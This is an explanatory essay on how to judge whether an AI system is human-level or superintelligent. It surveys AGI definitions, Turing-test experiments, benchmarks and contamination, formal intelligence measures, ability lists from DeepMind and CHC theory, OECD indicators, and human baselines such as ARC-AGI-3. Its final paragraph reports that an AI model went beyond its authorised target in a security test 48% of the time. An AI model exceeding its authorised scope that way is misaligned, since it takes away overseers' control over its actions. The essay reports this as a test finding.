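# How to judge whether an AI system is human-level or superintelligent: the abilities required and the tests for them

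## What "human-level" and "superintelligent" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do tasks for which people use their minds, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. People call a system "human-level" when it performs as well as humans do, and "superintelligent" when it performs far better. To measure whether a system meets either description, somebody must first specify the tasks and the people it is compared with.

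For most of its history, AI has been narrow, with each system doing one kind of task. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives the example of models that drive cars. A general system can take on many kinds of task, including some its builders never prepared it for. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it in terms of economically valuable work. *Human-level* AI matches a stated group of humans on a stated set of abilities. A *superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

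Writers do not always distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, uses both terms for an intellect far beyond humans in every relevant domain. By that definition, a machine that only matched an ordinary adult in every domain would not be AGI, though it would be under the more common definition. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

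"Human-level" is the more ambiguous term because it doesn't specify which people the system is compared with, or on which abilities. A program that translates French better than a second-year student but worse than a professional translator is human-level compared with the student but not with the professional. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, but nobody calls it human-level, because long division is a tiny part of what people do with their minds. People choose different thresholds for how large a part would be enough.

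### Where the term AGI came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) first appeared in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that fully automated military production could make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. He defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in practically any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes this definition at the start of its own attempt to define AGI.

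A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by people trying to build general intelligence, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed the name that caught on, "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates the proposal to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001.

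*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented the term as a name for a body of research that had lacked one. It defines an AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. This definition does not mention humans, so a system could satisfy it and still fall well short of an ordinary adult. Gubrud's definition uses the human brain as the standard, so the term had two meanings before it was widely known.

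### The Turing test

The idea of settling the matter with a single test is much older. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator has to work out which of two hidden players is a person and which is a machine.

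Typing hides voice and appearance, and the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's example questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a small chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

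Turing also saw that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks differently from a human. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. He was offering the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so failing it would prove little.

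Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since run the experiment on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. They began with a simpler version. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant spent five minutes with a single partner, human or machine. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. The weakness of this format is that participants don't have to choose between two candidates, so a trusting participant can call every partner human.

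The three-party study followed in 2025 and has since passed peer review. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Some models received only background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

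The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. At 50%, interrogators do no better than chance.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
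| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system passes this test if interrogators can't reliably tell it from a person, but that would also happen if they were bored and guessed at random. ELIZA was included to rule this out. Interrogators identified it as a machine in about three games out of four, so they were paying attention. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than chance, which is more than a pass requires. Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. It won 59% of its games, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

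This exceeds Turing's forecast by a wide margin. Yet the two researchers did not present it as proof of general intelligence, and two of their findings show why. GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half without the persona prompt, although its knowledge and abilities were unchanged. GPT-4o, a modern language model, did no better than a program from the 1960s. Neither result would make sense if the test ranked systems by intelligence.

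What the interrogators did with their five minutes matters too. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in only 12% did they probe knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of writing, and one of the more reliable reasons for picking a witness as the human was that the witness did *not* know something. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. (Turing's wrong sum would have served his machine well.)

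Jones and Bergen argue that the models did not win by simple tricks. Each game set a machine against a real person, so the machine had to seem more human than its rival, and slang alone would hardly achieve that. This reasonably supports the claim that the models imitate people well in short conversations, but it does not establish that they are intelligent. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is better understood as a measure of humanlikeness. They also did not recruit experts in AI or psychology as interrogators or pay anyone for correct answers, so interrogators with more expertise or incentive might still identify the machines.

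The LLaMa row also shows how much the result depends on which humans take part. With the same prompt design and rules, the model beat the human witnesses among Prolific workers (65%) but not among undergraduates (45%), who may have been able to test each other on campus gossip and shared slang. The claim that LLaMa is human-level at five-minute chat is hard to assess without knowing which of these groups served as witnesses and judges.

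### The vocabulary of testing

Most AI testing today relies on *benchmarks* rather than an interrogator. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can use to compare systems. SuperGLUE, for example, is a set of eight language tasks that include reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. To compare a system with people, testers also need a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks.

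Benchmarks become less useful as AI systems improve. *Beyond rating scales*, a paper on language models in psychological assessment, counted twenty models above human performance on tests of this kind by September 2022, though the human score came from non-experts. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If twenty systems all scored between 97% and 99%, the gaps between them could be noise, and the test could not measure further progress.

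A high score can also overstate a system's ability. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data, which inflates its score. Turing's chess problem shows the difficulty. The side to move has a king and a rook against a lone king and can mate in one, and the answer is on the next line of a paper available online. A model that gives the right move may be able to play chess, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data. Turing's sum is more revealing, because the paper's answer, 105621, is wrong, so a model that gives it is not adding. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets because of contamination, and note that many of the good benchmarks now available are fully public.

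Testers always test a model inside a *harness*, the software that determines what the model sees, remembers and can use during a test. One harness might let a model use a calculator while another doesn't, and the same model will then get different scores. The persona prompt had a similar effect, because it changed GPT-4.5's input without changing the model. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testers can at least keep the harness constant. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that runs nine benchmarks through the same harness.

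A *cognitive profile* lists a system's scores on separate abilities without adding them up. Human profiles have peaks and dips, but AI profiles tend to be *jagged*, far above human level on some abilities and far below it on others. A system might outscore 99% of adults at reasoning but only 10% at learning a new skill from experience. More testing cannot settle whether such a system is human-level, because the answer depends on how much weight someone decides to give the weak score.

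### The decisions a judge has to make

Judging whether a system is human-level or superintelligent requires a series of such decisions, and the early ones limit the choices available in later ones.

1. Which abilities must the system have?
2. Which humans should it match: average adults, trained professionals, or the best in each field?
3. Which tests of verbal, nonverbal and mathematical reasoning can still tell strong systems apart?
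4. How should perception, memory and planning enter the judgement, given that a written exam barely touches them?
5. What would count as knowing how the physical world behaves, and as knowing chemistry?
6. Can the system forecast events that have not happened yet, where no answer exists for it to have memorised?
7. How should the separate results combine into one verdict, and may a great strength make up for a serious weakness?
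8. How far above humans, and on how many abilities, must a system be before it is superintelligent?
9. How can the criteria go into a forecasting question so precisely that strangers would later agree on the answer?
10. When a company or a commentator announces that AGI has arrived, which of these choices did they make, and does the evidence fit them?
11. How much do the tests support, and what do they leave open?

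## Choosing which abilities the system must have

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of criterion for general intelligence. Some list cognitive abilities and test a system on each. Some measure how well a system achieves goals across many environments, and others measure how efficiently it learns new skills. OpenAI, in its charter, uses performance at paid work.

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which abilities are required. Suppose a program can do everything an accountant does after training on a billion old tax returns, but needs a million practice games to learn draughts. Accountancy is paid work, so the program is a step towards AGI by OpenAI's definition. If intelligence means learning efficiently, the program has very little. If it is judged against a list of abilities, its score depends on how many of them accountancy requires.

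### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They collected about seventy definitions of intelligence from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers, and distilled them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this sentence into a formula:

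$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen so far.
- μ is one environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
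- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ is the agent's intelligence. It is the sum of the agent's expected rewards in all the environments, after multiplying each reward by 2 to the power of −K(μ).

This multiplier gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so an agent that earns 0.8 there adds about 0.0008 to its score. A perfect result in a 20-bit environment would add about 0.000001. Simulating a law firm would take a much longer program, so success at running one would add almost nothing to the score.

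Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. If a programmer finds a 500-bit program that produces an environment, K(μ) is at most 500 bits, but a shorter program might exist. To rule that out, the programmer would have to know what every shorter program does. Some never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Legg and Joel Veness (2011) approximated the measure by generating environments at random in a tiny programming language, which was enough to compare some simple learning programs.

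The choice of reference computer causes another problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad enough choice can give a dull agent a score close to the maximum and a very capable agent a score close to the minimum.

The formula is attractive because it does not depend on human beings. It puts every agent on one scale that continues past the human level, which would suit a definition of superintelligence. But that independence also makes it a poor guide to whether a system is human-level, since nobody knows what a human would score.

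### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can produce skill by building in the answers or by training a system on enormous amounts of data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to learn new skills.

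Chollet's formula combines three quantities. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of a task's solution that the training examples do not supply. *Priors* are the part the system had from the start. *Experience* is the amount of relevant information the system receives during training. For each task, he divides the generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. He averages the result over the courses of training that would bring the system to the required skill, weights it by the value of having that skill, and then averages over all the tasks in question.

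Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for both. Program A has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its result is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. Program B has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its result is 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this measure, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task.

The idea fits the common intuition that a child who picks up a game in ten minutes is brighter than one who needs a month. It also deals with contamination in principle, because a system gets no credit for knowing answers it has already seen.

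In practice the formula is as hard to compute as Legg and Hutter's, since Chollet also defines his quantities by the lengths of shortest programs. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders struggle even to estimate a model's experience. People have priors too, because evolution gave them some built-in grasp of objects and space, and Chollet's answer is to compare systems only on tasks that rely on the priors humans are born with. (He wrote a set of visual puzzles on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.)

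Another, more basic objection is that a system that had learned every human skill very inefficiently would score badly on learning efficiency despite having the skills. Anyone worried about what such a system could do would not care how much data it had needed. I think learning efficiency matters most for tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

 

### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than "human-level" because a system must outperform people rather than match them, and must work largely on its own.

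The case for this criterion is that many people care whether machines can take over their jobs. Real work also tests abilities in combination, with the interruptions and missing information of a workplace. Burnell and colleagues prefer a list of abilities, but still think developers must test a system on the actual work before deploying it.

Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how work is measured. A system that could do all desk work but no manual work would pass if work were measured by wages and fail if it were measured by hours, assuming desk work made up 60% of wages but 45% of working hours. The result also depends on the period, because the work people do changes. Self-driving farm machines could outperform humans at most of the work people did in 1800, when the majority worked on the land, without being generally intelligent.

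Money is an even less reliable sign. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects economic definitions because a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also earn billions. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

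In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gives a practical reason for not starting from work tasks. A modern economy has thousands of them, and each draws on several abilities at once, so failing a task does not by itself show which ability an AI system lacks.

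### Listing cognitive abilities

A list of abilities can show where a system falls short, and psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests for many of those abilities. The main weakness of a list is that somebody has to decide what goes on it and how much each item counts.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory* of human intelligence. Raymond Cattell distinguished the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from accumulated knowledge, and John Horn added further broad abilities. John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results for a 1993 book. The combined theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as mental rotation at the bottom.

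The theory comes mainly from *factor analysis*, a statistical method used to look for a few dimensions behind many test scores. Suppose people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. Vocabulary and general knowledge scores correlate at 0.7, the two spatial scores at 0.6, and each verbal score correlates with each spatial score at 0.3. Factor analysis would group the tests into a verbal and a spatial ability. Because the verbal and spatial scores also correlate somewhat with each other, it would also suggest a general ability behind all four.

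Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They divide this thinking into ten domains worth 10% each, and each domain into narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (finding a rule from examples, 4%), deduction (2%), theory of mind (working out what other people know or want, 2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%). One theory-of-mind question describes a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier, and the system has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould.

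The points do not always reflect importance. Speed consists of ten abilities worth 1 point each, including moving a mouse pointer, so drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They provide specifications and sample questions rather than a fixed benchmark, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. Two testers may therefore give the same system different scores.

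Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Their list has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Legg, who co-invented the formula that makes no reference to humans, also helped write this list, which is based on studies of people.

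The table gives both lists in full, each with the nearest place for its items in the other.

| CHC-based list | Nearest place in the DeepMind list | DeepMind list | Nearest place in the CHC-based list |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | Perception | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | Generation (text, speech, actions) | Writing, synthesised voice |
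| Mathematical ability | Reasoning, problem solving | Attention | No separate item |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions | Learning | Long-term memory storage |
| Working memory | Executive functions | Memory | General knowledge, long-term storage and retrieval |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory | Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematical ability |
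| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory | Metacognition | Avoiding hallucinations, in part |
| Visual processing | Perception | Executive functions | Planning, adaptation, working memory |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation | Problem solving | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematical ability |
| Speed | None | Social cognition (composite) | Theory of mind, in part |

### Where the two lists disagree

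Speed makes up a tenth of the score on the CHC-based list from Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind leave it off their list of ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want testers to record it for every faculty. A system that answered everything correctly but took a day over each answer could do well on all ten DeepMind faculties but score no more than 90% on the CHC-based list.

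Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. It includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing and correcting errors. The closest item in the CHC-based list is avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It is worth 4 points. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and to answer well, a system must point out that he never fought there. The question tests whether a system resists a false premise, which is only a small part of knowing its own limits.

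Lists of abilities also differ in how they treat social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains, with theory of mind under reasoning and the recognition of facial expressions under vision. Burnell and colleagues make it a separate faculty, which also covers cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. A judge who thinks that dealing with people is central to human intelligence has good reason to prefer the list by Burnell and colleagues.

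Burnell and colleagues also include *knowledge discovery*, the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. The CHC-based list omits this because it covers what well-educated people can commonly do, and most of them don't make scientific discoveries. It does give 3 points for generating images and short videos, whereas Burnell and colleagues count direct image generation among the abilities that AI systems have and humans lack, since people can draw but can't produce an image or video just by thinking of it.

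Neither list covers many physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators, although fuller versions of CHC theory include touch, smell and movement. Burnell and colleagues mention motor control as one kind of generation and leave touch and smell for later versions. Excluding physical abilities is reasonable if AGI is a claim about thinking, because a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. It is harder to justify if the claim is that a system can do what people do.

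Neither list includes forecasting real events as a separate ability, although some writers define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. Both lists do include skills that forecasting uses. The CHC-based list has probability and planning, and the DeepMind list has causal reasoning and the calibration of confidence. But a system could do well on exams of each of these skills and still be poor at estimating whether a government will fall by Christmas, so a judge who wants to test forecasting has to add it to the list.

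A deeper disagreement is over whether workarounds should count. Many AI systems cannot store new long-term memories, so developers give them a very long text to read each time or let them search through files. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions" and want to test the underlying ability instead. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and will not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system accomplishes rather than how, so for memory they want to measure only how well it keeps track of information over time. A system that kept perfect notes might therefore meet their memory requirement but not the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' CHC-based list. Burnell and colleagues accept, however, that tools can make a test measure the wrong ability. If a system looks up a historical date online, for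 example, the test measures searching instead of memory.

Neither list is easy to apply in full. When Burnell and colleagues published theirs in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five of its ten faculties where good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Lists that include bodies and emotions

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Sam Adams and colleagues, 2012) gives an older, broader list of fourteen areas of competence. It includes memory, reasoning and planning, but also actuation (moving and handling things), motivation, emotion and building things. The paper also proposes scenarios that would require many of these at once, such as learning what a child learns at preschool, or passing Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house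 and make a cup of coffee.

Scenarios like these are hard to pass with a collection of separate tricks, but a failure is hard to interpret. A robot may fail to make coffee because it lacks basic knowledge about kitchens or because it has a bad grip. Motivation and emotion are hard to judge for a different reason, which is that a system might act on goals and respond well to other people's feelings without having any feelings itself. Whether that is enough depends on whether the judge is assessing the system's performance or its similarity to a human mind.

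The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which the organisation released in June 2025 as a beta version, cover nine domains. Each has a five-level scale, from problems that AI solved long ago at level 1 to the full human ability at level 5. In its *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the OECD rated the best systems of November 2024:

| Level | Domains |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
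| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

These ratings are now old. *From PISA to AI* left "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 to the next edition, and the OECD planned its first update for early 2026. The experts also built the scales by putting what AI could already do at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The clustering at levels 2 and 3 is therefore partly a result of that design, and is weak evidence of how far AI has left to go.

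The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But the ratings describe the state of the art across all systems, so nine different systems could each reach level 5 in one domain. In creativity, for instance, the level 3 rating came from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while the OECD considered language models typical of level 2. A judge of AGI would therefore have to require a single system to reach level 5 in all nine domains.

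Also, level 5 on the OECD's scales does not always mean ordinary human ability. For creativity, level 4 corresponds to the general population, with tasks such as writing a wedding speech. The examples for level 5 include an internationally bestselling autobiographical book and a fashion style that dominates the market, which most people could not produce. The OECD acknowledges that its scales are inconsistent about whether they compare AI with average people or experts.

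Despite these problems, the indicators can connect abilities with paid work. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026) compares AI's levels in the nine domains with the levels that each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work. A judge could use the same method to assess which jobs a system has the abilities for, without testing it on thousands of separate tasks. The technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

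### What tests of people can justify

Factor analysis can justify grouping human abilities. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on another, a psychologist can treat both tests as measures of the same broad ability. The method cannot show that each broad ability should count for a tenth of the total score. It also cannot show that a list of abilities is complete, because an ability appears in the results only if someone included a test for it.

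It also misses abilities that everyone has, because factor analysis works on differences between people, and if nobody fails a test, there are no differences to analyse. Nearly every adult knows that a dropped glass bottle will probably break on concrete, so a question about it would be useless in an intelligence test for adults. It is a sensible question for a machine, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues had to go beyond the abilities that differ between people to include it.

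Psychologists also disagree about CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they cite critics, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. In 2019, Canivez and Youngstrom challenged the evidence for the theory and how practitioners use it.

The most important objection is that abilities which go together in people need not go together in machines. People share a brain structure and a long childhood, and most have similar schooling. AI systems develop differently and can have combinations of abilities that would be extraordinary in a person. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which in a person would suggest severe amnesia. Abilities may also have to be divided differently for machines. A person has to see or touch words to read them, but a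 language model receives text directly, so Burnell and colleagues added text perception as a separate kind of perception.

Some evidence, however, suggests that language models' abilities go together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the researchers found a general factor much like the one in people. But larger models also tended to score higher on that factor, so part of the pattern may be that more computing power improves everything at once. The tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, all of which a model can learn from text, so they could not show whether those abilities go together with hearing, long-term memory or social skill.

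Burnell and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities that aren't on the list. They call the importance of their ten faculties a hypothesis, and say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each one affects real tasks.

A list of abilities from human psychology is best seen as an inventory of what people can do. Testers can reasonably use it to decide whether a machine can do the same things, but they can't take the shortcuts that psychologists take with people. For example, the Wechsler Abbreviated Scale of Intelligence has a short form that estimates a person's general ability from a vocabulary test and a set of visual patterns. A tester couldn't infer from those two results whether a machine could remember the conversation the next day.

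## Choosing which humans to compare it with

After choosing which abilities to test, a judge must choose whose scores the system has to match. The comparison group could be well-educated adults, a cross-section of the population, people trained in the skill, the best person alive, or humanity as a whole. The same system can match one of these groups and fall short of another.

### From the educated adult to all of humanity

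Hendrycks and colleagues chose the well-educated adult as their standard because they wanted to measure abilities that such people often have, rather than the combined knowledge of all of them. But they say that a full score on their tests represents mastery of everything they test, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Their sample questions include one on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would get both wrong.

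Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would rather measure real people. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability, but they set the education requirement because they also want to know how systems will cope with real-world situations, which often call for knowledge gained at school. This baseline works badly for specialised skills. Most adults can't read Finnish, for example, so a system that knew a hundred words of it would beat the median adult.

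Comparing the system only with people who have the skill avoids that problem. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, rated systems against "skilled adults". For example, they would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. They rated narrow systems separately from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most of those tasks.

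| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
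| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

(Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it is general without being AI.)

A system's level depends on who counts as skilled. A chess program that beats 90% of people who know the rules would be an Expert, but it might beat only a third of tournament players.

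The best human is easy to identify in chess, which has world rankings. Nobody knows who is best at remembering stories or reading faces, so testers can only find the best person in their sample. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest mark instead, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best person also differs between abilities, so a system that matched the best human at everything would be far more capable overall than any actual person.

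Testers can compare an AI system with "all of humanity" in two ways. They can count a problem as solvable by humans if anybody in a large group solves it. Or they can compare the system with what people achieve by working together for years, such as developing a vaccine, which no test of individuals measures.

### One score, three verdicts

Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions about contracts and gets 78 right. All the numbers in this example are invented.

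| Compared with | Their score | Verdict on the system's 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 55 | Above human level |
| Lawyer at the 90th percentile of the profession | 86 | Below expert level |
| Best person tested | 97 | Below the best human |

All three verdicts are correct. If the median lawyer scored 74, the system would also count as Competent at this task on the scale from Morris and colleagues. A company could announce that its system had passed human level at reading contracts, and a law firm could reply that it was worse than a good lawyer, even if they agreed on how to mark every answer.

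### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a way of making such comparisons for all ten of the faculties on their list. It has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, isolate the faculty in question, vary in format, and range from easy to very hard for people. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.
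2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

A system that falls below the sample's median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, according to Burnell and colleagues, and will probably struggle in some real-world settings. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample and will probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

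The claim about matching half the sample is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat half the sample at memory, but only a quarter at both memory and reasoning, and only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) at all ten. In reality, people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the share beaten at all ten would be larger, though still less than half. The claim about the 99th percentile is closer to true of all ten together. Even if the top 1% were different people for every faculty, only 10% of the sample could beat the system at anything.

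The percentages are also uncertain. A system can give very different answers when it repeats a task, so the 78 in the contract example might have been 72 or 84 on another attempt. Tasks may be badly written or may measure something other than the intended faculty. The size of the human sample also matters, because in a group of 100 people, the one or two best performers determine where the 99th percentile falls.

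### Human scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a human baseline can depend on the way testers summarise human performance. In this set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI has reportedly put the average human at 48%. Both figures can be true, because every game could be solved by someone even if the average person scored only 48%.

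The 100% is a condition for including a game. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them independently completed every level. The developers had to revise any game that didn't meet this requirement. No one had to solve all the games, and participants attempted only about nine in a session.

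An average person could therefore fail about half the time. If each of ten people had a 48% chance of solving a game, at least two would solve it 98.5% of the time, so nearly every game would pass.

A player who completed every level could also score 48%. For each level, the scoring rule divides a baseline number of actions by the number the player took, then squares the result. Taking 44% more actions than the baseline on every level would give a score of (1/1.44)², or 48%.

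The 48% figure needs more caution than the 100% figure. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists only AI systems in its results tables. It does give a figure of 48%, but for how often an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in a security test.

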